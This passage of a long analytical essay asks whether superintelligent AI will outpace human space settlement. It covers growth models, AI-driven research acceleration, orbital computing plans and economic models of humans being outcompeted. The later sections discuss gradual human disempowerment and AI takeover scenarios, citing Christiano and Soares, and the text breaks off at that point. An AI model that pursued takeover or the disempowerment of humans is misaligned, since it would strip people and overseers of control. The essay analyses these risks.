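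More research effort would then speed up technology in general, but less than proportionally, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and people working in parallel get in each other's way. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold over that decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows by a thousand times that amount.

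The allowance for slow experiments is the weakest part of this calculation, because no amount of thinking can replace an experiment that has to run for twenty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that average progress can be very fast even if some fields make no progress. That is a good answer for technology as a whole, but it doesn't help settlers much, since the fields they depend on, such as human reproduction and closed ecosystems, are the most likely to lag. Probes depend mainly on computing, robotics and materials. A technology explosion would therefore probably widen the gap between what machines and people can do in space.

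The industrial explosion comes next. Factories have always needed workers, who can't be manufactured, so an economy gains very little by building more factories than it can staff. AI that could do any mental job could also control robots, which can be mass-produced. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimated how fast an economy without human workers could grow, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another.

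The standard textbook form of this calculation is:

x = Ax + rBx

Here x is the output of each industry, A is the amount of each input used up in making one unit of output, including wear on machines, B is the stock of machines and buildings needed to produce one unit a year, and r is the growth rate. In this equation, everything the economy makes either replaces something used up or adds to its capital. With a single industry, it simplifies to r = (1 − A)/B. If each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and needs 70 cents of capital, r is 0.5/0.7, or about 71 per cent a year, and output doubles in roughly a year.

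Binder found that the full set of industries would also double about once a year with the production methods of 2017. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. It is about 20 months if people consume half of the output, and closer to two years if the economy stops using fossil fuels. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the doubling time, because they are a small part of total output. The present economy grows much more slowly mainly because we consume about four-fifths of what we make and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

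Binder also considers tasks that robots might never learn to do. If humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed by automation could move into those jobs, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. Growth would be slower at first because few autonomous robots exist yet. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

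Governments might prevent all this, but Binder doubts that they could for long, because a country that allowed the robots would become vastly richer than its neighbours within a few years. These arguments about incentives are much less solid than the tables.

### From a robot factory to the Sun's whole output

Suppose the build-out has produced ten million robots, and that they can build and equip another ten million in a year. If the number of robots keeps doubling every year, there will be more than ten billion after ten years, more than one for every person alive.

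Energy use shows how much further the doubling could go. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, humanity produces about 0.01 per cent as much power as Earth receives in sunlight. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's output, so the Sun produces roughly 20 trillion times as much power as humanity does, a difference of about 44 doublings.

| Doublings | Size compared with today's industry | Energy use | Years if each takes 12 months | Years if each takes 20 months | Years if each takes 24 months |
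|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 times | A tenth of the sunlight reaching Earth | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 13 | 8,000 times | Most of the sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | 22 | 26 |
| 44 | 18 trillion times | Nearly all of the Sun's output | 44 | 73 | 88 |

Industry would have to leave Earth long before the last row. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if fusion plants produced half as much power as Earth receives from sunlight, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. Energy use would reach that level after about 12 doublings. A sustained industrial explosion would therefore push machines into space within about 12 to 25 years, even if no one wanted to live there.

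The later doublings are much less certain than the first few. Binder's tables describe factories on Earth, which have air, water, roads and concentrated ores, and nobody has comparable tables for the asteroids. But the conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. If each doubling in space took ten years, industry would still grow to use all of the Sun's output in a little over three centuries.

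Human populations cannot grow nearly as fast. A settlement of 1,000 people growing by 3 per cent a year would have fewer than 4,000 after 44 years, unless more people arrived from Earth. But an economy thousands of times larger than ours could afford to transport many people and build O'Neill's rotating habitats for them. So superintelligence might lead to far more human settlement than people would manage by themselves, if whoever controlled the machines wanted it.

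### How much of AI research AI already does

By late 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the research at two leading AI companies. In August, Anthropic's model Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either led the task or did large parts of it under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

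OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

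Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reported that part of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to delegate. It also says the researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that humans would keep their lead in ideas for much longer.

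These figures describe how people do research and do not directly measure how much faster AI is improving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining that question inside Anthropic. It found that scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's best guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

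Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, but the two numbers could both be roughly right. If AI made half of the research process 12 times as fast but did not speed up the other half, such as waiting for training runs, the whole process would be only 1.8 times as fast. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports a similar concern at OpenAI, that the tasks hardest to automate could hold back progress as they become a larger share of the work.

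METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the following 12 months but had little confidence in that finding. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

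Choosing what to try next is a different skill from finishing an assigned task. Anthropic tested it by taking difficult points from real research sessions and asking whether Claude could pick a better next step than the human researcher. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a whole line of research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported that OpenAI's agents still struggled with research judgement and with planning experiments.

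Still, a loop can start before AI has brilliant ideas. If AI can run many more experiments on the ideas people already have, progress will speed up until people run short of good ideas or the company runs short of chips. An intelligence explosion like the one in the aggressive scenario would also require AI to take over deciding what to try.

### What a trend line can show

Researchers can extrapolate from several trends in AI ability. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, fitted different curves to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures, which it attributed to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long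 they take a human expert. According to The Next Web, that length had been doubling every seven months and later doubled about every four. The faster rate multiplies the length by about eight each year, compared with a little over three at the older rate.

These curves are useful for predicting how AI will do on similar tests next year, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that they are little help in predicting when AGI will arrive. By 2018, models were beating people at a reading comprehension test but were useless for most real tasks. A trend in test scores may continue as predicted even if the tests don't measure the ability that AI lacks for real work.

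Task length is also a limited predictor of superintelligence because METR can measure it only on tasks that a person can finish. The scale therefore has no point at which a model counts as better than every human. A model's ability to complete month-long projects would not show whether it could design a starship that no human team could design.

The largest difficulty is that people did most of the research behind the existing trends. If AI takes over that research, the process that produces them will change, and progress could speed up sharply or run into obstacles that human researchers never reached. In 1945, the economist Wassily Leontief used input-output tables to predict US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, but his task was easier because the economy of 1950 still had the same kinds of factories and workers. Binder applies Leontief's method to an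 economy with no workers, which is a much larger step.

This uncertainty applies in both directions. The fact that an intelligence explosion has never happened does not rule one out, and a recent steepening in a trend is at least some evidence that the feedback has begun. Recent surprises have also tended to be towards faster progress. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

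### How soon it could arrive

In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse extended the trend of task length doubling every seven months and calculated that AI could automate many month-long intellectual tasks within three to six years. At the newer rate of one doubling every four months, the same growth would take about 20 to 40 months. In November 2026 Zvi wrote that, on a naive extrapolation, AI that fully improves itself may be less than a year away. He also listed ways this could be wrong, such as an unexpected bottleneck or a decision by the companies to stop.

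Binder leaves the date much more open, writing that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

These dates are for different milestones. A system might excel at AI research and still be worse than good lawyers or therapists at their jobs, so AI that improves itself could come years before AGI. Superintelligence is a higher standard than either, though it could follow quickly if the feedback loop is strong.

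According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and announced in September that it had achieved an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company may set an ambitious one to motivate staff or attract investors.

Superintelligence may arrive first whichever of these dates is right. Suppose a base on Mars received its first families in 2040. It would be about 2090 before anyone knew whether the settlers' grandchildren were healthy. Even if AGI took until 2050, that would leave forty years for superintelligence to follow. Settlement would come first only if AI arrived far later than any of these dates, or if people built a self-sufficient settlement very quickly, without waiting to see how the children turned out.

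### Crews, chips and satellites

Crewed exploration is still at an early stage. No one has walked on the Moon since December 1972. A US executive order in December 2025 set a target of returning by 2028 and placing the first parts of a permanent outpost there by 2030. China aims to land its first crew by 2030. NASA has long put the first crewed trip to Mars in the 2030s at the earliest. These are all targets, and NASA has already missed an earlier one, which was to return to the Moon by 2024.

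The positions of Earth and Mars also allow efficient launches to Mars only about every 26 months, so engineers who discover a fault may have to wait more than two years to try a corrected design. An economy doubling every year would grow more than fourfold in that time.

Settling another world would take more than landing on it. Nobody has yet built a base there, let alone one that could survive without Earth, and a settlement would still need deliveries even with the pilot plant Turyshev proposes. Its population would also grow slowly without immigration. At the 1 per cent annual growth in Turyshev's example, a settlement of 1,000 would take about 230 years to reach 10,000.

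SpaceX, which many people associate with settling Mars, has also announced plans to put computers in space on a huge scale. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes these plans as public ambitions that engineers have yet to validate. One is Terafab, a chip factory in Austin, Texas, planned with Tesla and the AI company xAI. Another is a fleet of solar-powered AI satellites. The third is a mass driver on the Moon, an electromagnetic track that would throw cargo into space without rockets.

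| Project | What has happened | What is still a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Terafab | The companies announced it in March 2026 | Chips drawing a terawatt of power in total each year, with about 80 per cent going to orbit |
| AI1 satellites | SpaceX unveiled the first design in June 2026 | Up to a million satellites, with launches reaching about a gigawatt of computing a year by the end of 2027 |
| Lunar mass driver | Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has proposed it | Launching 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites a year into deep space |

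Each AI1 satellite would have about 120 kilowatts of computing, so a million of them would have 120 gigawatts. At full output, Terafab would produce enough chips for orbit to fill that fleet in under two months, so either later satellites would have to be much larger or SpaceX would need permission for many more of them. Ivliev puts Terafab's target at about 50 times the world's AI chip production at the time the companies announced the target.

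The mass driver is the most distant of the three. On 31 October 2026, Musk wrote that it could add a petawatt of computing a year, according to The News International's *Elon Musk proposes Moon mass driver for Petawatt-scale AI compute*. A petawatt is roughly 50 times humanity's current rate of energy use. Reaching it would require mines and factories on the Moon, and nobody has built either there. If such a project ever succeeded, it would almost certainly be because robots were already doing most of the work.

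Even a small part of these plans would put far more computing than people into space. A million AI1 satellites would need as much power as about 6,000 of the 1,000-person settlements Turyshev described. Ivliev reports that Google and Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, are also pursuing computing in orbit, so the idea doesn't depend on Musk alone. The satellites have no crew to keep alive and can start earning money soon after launch, while a town on Mars may need subsidies for generations.

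The projects could also help settlers. Cheaper rockets can carry people, and a lunar factory that makes solar panels for satellites could make them for houses. But a company with factories on the Moon may not need people to settle there, especially if its robots improve as quickly as its chips.

Ivliev also mentions the astronomer Michael Garrett, who has proposed that AI overtakes settlement in civilisations generally. On Earth, a long halt to AI development is perhaps the most plausible way for settlement to come first. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him, according to The Indian Express. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. A slowdown of a few years could give researchers time to make AI safer, but it would hardly affect whether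 superintelligence or settlement came first. For settlement to come first, the halt would have to last for decades while spaceflight kept advancing. Whoever enforced it would need to allow the robots and software that settlers depend on, but stop anyone from turning them into something more capable.

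## Economic and evolutionary models of the human share

If nobody halts AI and superintelligence arrives before the settlers do, competition alone could reduce people to a tiny part of the civilisation, as Moravec expected, even if the machines never attack anyone. Economists and philosophers have modelled this since the 1990s. Their models show that the human share of the work can collapse while the human share of the wealth does not. Each result holds only for the growth rates, laws and preferences assumed, so the models can't be used to predict which future we will get.

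### Who owns the fast-growing part

Imagine that people hold 99.9 per cent of off-world industry and expand it by 3 per cent a year. Machines that belong only to themselves hold the other 0.1 per cent and double it every year, roughly the pace Binder calculated for an economy without workers. After t years, the ratio of machine industry to human industry is:

M/H = (0.1/99.9) × (2/1.03)<sup>t</sup>

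| Year | Human industry | Machine industry | Machine share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 134 | 102 | 43% |
| 20 | 180 | 105,000 | 99.8% |
| 30 | 242 | 107 million | 99.9998% |

Nobody takes anything from the people in this example, and after thirty years they are more than twice as rich as at the start. The starting shares make little difference. If the machines began with a thousand times less, they would overtake people only about ten years later. The gap in growth rates matters far more. If the machines grew by 4 per cent a year instead of doubling, they would need about 700 years to catch up.

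In a version where people own the machines, the same robots build the same factories and still do almost all the work after twenty years, but people own everything and have nearly 600 times as much as in the first version.

Owners can still lose their share by spending. If one owner reinvests all profits and doubles their holdings each year, while another spends a tenth of profits and grows by 90 per cent, the spender's share falls from a half to about a quarter after 20 years, and to under 10 per cent after 44 years, when industry would be using the Sun's whole output. So a company that machines run purely for growth could displace human shareholders who spend some of their profits.

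The law could also move the world from one version to the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility of giving digital minds the right to earn wages and hold property. There are good moral reasons to do this if such minds can suffer, but any machine that owned itself would no longer add to human wealth. Voting rights would be an even harder problem, since one vote per AI would give most of the power to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest.

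### Bostrom's two senses of losing

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways in which beings like us could be outcompeted. They could dwindle until they died out, or they could keep their numbers and property while others made up a growing share of the total. The people in the table are outcompeted only in the second sense.

Bostrom's concern extended beyond biological humans to "eudaemonic" agents, beings whose lives contain things like love, play and curiosity. He asked what would happen to them if evolution ran unchecked among minds that could copy and edit themselves. In one of his scenarios, uploads find it efficient to hand over one mental function after another to standard software modules, until a busy and very advanced economy contains no one who is conscious. In another, the minds stay conscious but give up leisure and humour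 because these don't help them compete.

He considered the objection that humour and music evolved because they bring benefits, as a peacock's tail does, by displaying their owner's quality. But he thought future minds might be able to prove their quality with less effort. It is hard to say whether he was right, since human tastes have already survived a great deal of economic competition. That competition has always been among humans, though, so firms have not had the option of hiring workers without a sense of humour.

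Bostrom's argument needs only variation, inheritance and competition for something scarce. It doesn't estimate how fast the process would happen or show that such minds would ever arise.

### Hanson's economy of uploads

The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, tried to work out what would happen if designing AI from scratch proved so hard that people learned to copy brains first. That order now looks wrong, but much of the economics applies to any worker that can be copied.

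Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She will agree to be copied if she expects the copy's life to be worth living, and a lender will pay for the copy's hardware if its wages can cover the loan. The copy needs no childhood or training, so it can start work immediately. As long as lawyers earn more than the lowest wage she would accept, she keeps making copies, and each copy pushes the wage down. A few uploads willing to do this are enough to fill the profession, even if most find it appalling.

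Gizmodo reports Hanson's later account of where the wage would settle. In symbols, it is:

w = c + T/n + p

In this formula, c is the cost of running the upload, T is the cost of training one for the job, n is the number of trained copies that share the training cost, and p is the amount needed to get two good candidates to compete. If hardware cost $1,000 a year, training cost $1 million across 10,000 copies, and p were $50, the wage would be $1,150 a year, or about $3 a day. That would by definition cover an upload's running costs, but it wouldn't be enough for a person to live on in a rich country.

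Selection would then change what the workers wanted. Lenders would look for capable people willing to work hard for low pay, whose copies would soon outnumber everyone else's. Hanson expected the most-copied workers to value life even when it was hard or short, and to regard the deletion of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a party they had attended.

Hanson argued that biological people would do well in this economy because total wealth would rise, so anyone with a broad mix of investments could stop working and still get richer. He advised his readers to diversify, and warned those who didn't want to be copied to expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". He preferred taxing uploads to banning them, though he admitted in a footnote that, per head, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. He calculated that an upload with a body 7 millimetres tall could think and move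 about 260 times as fast as a person, and that billions of these uploads could live in one high-rise building.

By 2016 Hanson had turned the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for "emulation"). In his summary in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), all humans must quickly retire, but they are collectively rich. Most ems are copies of the best few hundred people and typically think a thousand times as fast as a human. They crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of Earth to humans, "at least for a while". The era may last only a year or two, and Hanson did not claim to know what came next.

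The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the humans would own most of the wealth while contributing nothing, and that the ems would vastly outnumber them. If the ems thought like people, he expected them to do terrible things to the owners, since even a small risk of conflict in each em generation would add up. At a thousand times human speed, a thirty-year generation passes in 11 days. If each generation had a 0.1 per cent chance of conflict, the cumulative chance would be about 63 per cent over thirty calendar years, or 6 to 7 per cent if the em era lasted two years.

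In 1994 Hanson argued against banishing uploads to space or treating them as property, because uploads integrated into human society would be less likely to turn on humans. Short people could in theory rise up and kill tall people, he reasoned, but they don't, because the two groups live and trade together and nobody knows who would be next. His advice is sensible for uploads who remember being human, but less reassuring about machines that never were. People who want to keep their share by owning the machines also can't easily follow his advice against treating them as property.

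### Wages under full automation

Most people own very little and live on their wages. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey models of how AI might affect growth, wages and the labour share, which is the fraction of output that goes to workers. Wages can rise even while the labour share falls. If the share fell from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent while output grew a thousandfold, the same number of workers would earn ten times as much.

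Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built a model in which both can happen. They break all work into small tasks of differing complexity. A threshold rises over time, and machines can do every task below it. The economy needs all the tasks, so a shortage of one holds back the rest:

Y = A × [∫ y(i)<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> dΦ(i)]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

Y is output, A is productivity, y(i) is how much of task i gets done, and Φ describes how complex the tasks are. σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and Korinek and Suh set it below 1. F is the fraction of tasks machines can do, K is the amount of capital, and L is the amount of labour. With A = 1 and σ = 0.5, the formula reduces to Y = 1/[F²/K + (1 − F)²/L] while workers are still scarce. The table shows the results for three units of capital and one of labour.

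| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.71 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
| 70% | 3.95 | 1.40 | 36% |
| 75% or more | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |

Wages rise at first because machines take over some tasks and make the remaining human ones more valuable. Wages then fall as too many people crowd into too few tasks. At 75 per cent, workers compete directly with machines and earn exactly what a machine would earn for the same work.

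Building more machines can restore wages, but only while some tasks still need people. With ten times the capital, the wage at 75 per cent automation would be about 9.5. At full automation it would remain 1 however much capital was added, and the labour share would shrink towards zero. Wages can rise forever if human work includes enough tasks of unlimited complexity. Korinek and Suh also consider a limit on task complexity, because a brain has finite computing power, and they simulate full automation in twenty years and in five. In those scenarios, growth is about ten times as fast as usual, but wages collapse.

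In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson found a similar rise and fall with a simpler growth model, in which wages can eventually fall as fast as computer prices. If computer prices halved every two years, a wage falling at the same rate would lose 97 per cent of its value in a decade.

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth requires, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work but perhaps not all the supplementary work. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker, and the labour share again goes to zero. Fortune (2026) pointed out that machines might therefore never take over many present jobs, because the computing power would be used for more important work. Keeping a job for this reason would not make anyone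 powerful. In a published *Discussion* (2025), Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian describe the paper's predictions as applying to a world with abundant computing, which leaves open how people fare on the way there.

The wage in these models is a quantity of goods, but biological people need particular goods. Korinek and Suh show that a fixed supply of a resource such as minerals can stop growth and deepen the fall in wages. A robot can work in a vacuum on electricity alone, while a person needs farmland, air and heavy shielding. If people and robots must bid for the same matter and energy, a wage that covers a robot's upkeep might be too low to keep a person alive.

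People could reserve some jobs for themselves. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", give priests and judges as examples, and find that enough of them could keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, is sceptical of such hopes. People who want human priests and poets must be able to pay for them, so some humans must still have money from another source. So in the long run, nostalgic jobs could hardly be the source of people's wealth, though they could spread it among them.

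### Keeping control of what people own

These models assume that contracts and property rights hold, so they can't show whether human owners would keep what they had. Mechanize, a firm that wants to automate work and so has an interest in the answer, suggests in *Life after work* that humans could live like Qatari citizens, with robots in place of migrant workers. Migrants make up about 94 per cent of Qatar's workforce, while citizens receive minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month and can retire at 50.

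Qatar shows that a small minority can live very well from other people's labour under stable law. But an emir rules the country, and its citizens have much less political power than wealth. The state also controls the police and can send foreign workers home. If both the workers and the police were machines, the owners would depend on the loyalty of the group they were supposed to control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the general case for worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments, companies and cultures serve human interests partly because they can't work without people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs staff and customers. When AI can fill these roles, states and companies have less reason to serve people's interests. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a minister who takes an AI's advice gets better results than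 one who doesn't, and a firm that keeps humans involved loses business to one that removes them.

Each loss makes the next one more likely. Companies that barely need people could use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and a government that no longer relies on income tax would have less reason to resist. People might keep their votes and legal titles for a long time without getting much influence from them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human control, even if no AI seized power.

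Oil states give the argument some support, since rulers who can live on oil money have often ignored their subjects. Norway is a counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens still control the money. This suggests that sound institutions may survive sudden wealth if they exist before it arrives, but the comparison is limited because Norway still needs its people to run the country.

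Carlsmith responds by separating human labour from human values. He thinks human labour will certainly become uncompetitive, but a parent can protect their children by hiring a guard, without being good at fighting. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, every person could have lawyers, investors and bodyguards as capable as anyone else's, so people would stop being useful without losing control. This is a strong reply to the claim that uselessness alone is fatal, but it relies on ordinary people being able to afford good AI and on solving alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend.

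MacAskill and Moorhouse call the problem "value erosion". They point out that peaceful competition has mostly been good for people so far, and suggest that AI negotiators could help rivals agree to stop a race none of them wants. But they accept that competition might force people to hand things over whether or not this made anyone better off.

Carlsmith thinks a harder problem would remain even if alignment succeeded, because some values may be better at winning than others. He discusses the strategy-stealing assumption, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Under this assumption, if an agent that wants to make paperclips finds a way to get rich, an agent that cares about humanity can copy the method and spend the proceeds on people. The assumption can fail if the kinder agent refuses to lie or steal, or has to protect "the frail biological humans". A fleet carrying a town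 full of people, for example, would be less manoeuvrable than one without them. Biological humans could therefore put even the machines that care about them at a competitive disadvantage.

### The race at the frontier

Space adds territory with no owner. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, asked what kind of settlers would lead an expansion that had already run for a very long time. He assumed that settlers differ in what they want, that colonies are free to act on it, and that nobody enforces property in empty star systems, so the first to land gets the place. Settlers launch "seeds", which land at an "oasis" such as a star, grow there and launch more seeds. The average number of surviving offspring per colony at the front is:

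G = R(T − x/v) / (C × A)

R is what a colony can accumulate before it launches, and T is the time from one landing to the next. x is the distance the seeds travel, and v is their speed. C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds launched for each one that survives the trip. The front's maximum speed is the highest x/T for which G is at least 1.

Suppose G were 2 at the front, so that each colony had two surviving offspring. A colony could then launch earlier, when it was less rich, and have only one, but its descendants would be ahead of everyone else's. Colonies keep launching earlier until all the surplus has gone into speed, and on average only one seed from each colony at the front survives to found another. The reasons settlers at the front have for hurrying don't matter, since anyone who wanted something else has fallen behind.

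Hanson's formula applies to settlers of any kind, but it puts biological humans at a disadvantage. If machines travel 10 light years at half the speed of light and launch again after 5 years, their front advances at 10/25, or 40 per cent, of light speed. If people travel the same distance at a tenth of light speed and a landing party needs 300 years to grow into a town that can build ships, their front advances at 10/400, or 2.5 per cent. The machines would cross the galaxy in about 250,000 years and the people in four million. The human wave in this example moves at about 6 per cent of the machines' speed, and Hanson notes that even a second wave at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed reaches only half the volume.

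This might not be so bad for people who arrive late. Hanson compared the front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. His settlers are too impatient for slow projects, such as collecting all of a star's light, so they leave most of the resources behind. He conceded that his paper had hardly considered slower waves with different preferences, and called this perhaps its most serious omission. Biological humans might be one of those slower waves, unless more patient machines arrived first.

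Wei Dai objected in 1998 that selection for speed would apply only at the border, so the interior might stay relatively untouched. In an email headed *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson doubted that the interior would stay that way for long, but said somebody would have to work out a model to find out.

*Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, raises a different objection. Hanson's seeds travel short distances, so selection acts over many generations. The direct flights in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan might involve only two generations, so selection would have very little effect. These flights also need so little energy that even a settler obsessed with speed would have little reason to burn a whole planetary system at the start. Hanson's result is therefore most convincing for a long series of hops between neighbouring stars, and much weaker if the first civilisation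 to expand aims far away.

Carlsmith describes two dangers. The first is an ordinary race, in which everyone would rather slow down and waste less, so everyone gains from a deal. The second is "locusts", his name for settlers who only want to expand and consume. They would refuse any deal because they like burning galaxies. He admits that the physics might not reward them, and that they would at least have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships. One reader commenting on the Carlsmith talk guessed that the expected loss from unchecked locusts is about 20 per cent of the future's value, and saw more need for precautions if attackers have the advantage in space, which would make settled stars hard to defend.

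### What could stop the selection

Secure property rights would help humans most near Earth. A human shareholder in an asteroid mine could sue in a court on Earth, which is minutes away by radio. News of a theft at Proxima Centauri would take 4.2 years to reach Earth, and police travelling at half light speed would need another 8.4 years to get there. An economy that doubled every year would have grown more than 6,000-fold by then. Police would reach the far side of the galaxy more than 200,000 years after a theft there.

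Owners already living around a star might not need police to protect their property, because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, a cloud of dust around the star could destroy anything approaching at close to light speed. But the dust would protect whoever occupied the system, even if someone else legally owned it. A pension fund on Earth with a legal claim to a star 1,000 light years away would own very little in practice if the machines there rejected its claim.

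Bostrom's remedy was a single coordinating power, which he called a singleton. It could be anything from a democratic world government to a superintelligent machine, as long as it could solve the big coordination problems and had no rivals. It might ban the worst kinds of competitor, or tax them and subsidise eudaemonic agents until the fittest way to live was also a good one. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, agreed that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate at a crucial time. He had written in a 2003 message that nobody can take over evolution for long without unified control over the universe.

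Distances in space are too great for a central government to issue orders and wait for reports, so its colonies would have to share its values and keep them without supervision. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably do require limits on competition, but he worries at length about what those limits might involve. A power strong enough to stop locusts anywhere could also stop dissent and discovery. A singleton would also have no built-in reason to favour biological humans, and if it didn't, they would have nobody else to turn to.

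Countries could instead agree how to divide space before anyone reaches most of it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, bans countries from appropriating the Moon and other celestial bodies by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use or occupation. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space, but it has no system for allocating territory or resources. Since 2015, the United States has let its citizens own the materials they extract in space, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. A country can leave the treaty with one year's notice.

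The treaty bans owning territory but doesn't limit how much anyone may use, which is close to the conditions in Hanson's model. The first company to mine an asteroid would not own it but could take everything valuable in it. The treaty is still useful, because a country that tried to seize the Solar System would be openly breaking the law. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would make others more likely to intervene while they still could.

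Light-speed delay matters much less for an agreement that inspectors can enforce at the launch site. The first probes to other stars will all leave from the Solar System, where inspectors could check their instructions before departure. After that, the colonies could launch their own probes, and those probes would have to carry the agreement with them.

Early lock-in means fixing such rules so firmly that nobody can change them. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several ways AI might do this. A government could store a perfectly loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies, or two countries could build machines that enforce a treaty even after both regret it. Copying hardly weakens with distance, because a copy 1,000 light years away can have the same rules as the original, but it also preserves mistakes. The builders could let probes accept corrections by radio, but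 then anyone who forged or seized the authorisation to send them might control every colony in range.

Locked-in rules could easily be bad for people if whoever wrote them had other goals. But including a human share would take little from everyone else. Reserving one star system in every thousand for biological humans would give them about 100 million systems in this galaxy alone.

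## Whether machines in power would keep humans alive

Machines could reserve a few stars for people and give up very little, but no agreement would bind machines that had seized control. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano says that after an AI takeover the US president would have no more chance of stopping the machines than an ordinary person has of stopping the US military. Whether anyone survived would depend on the machines' goals and on how they had taken power.

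Most of the estimates below assume that a takeover has happened. A 50 per cent chance of mass death therefore means mass death in half of all takeovers, and the overall risk is lower.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. His *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gives three reasons why an AI that is indifferent to people would kill them.

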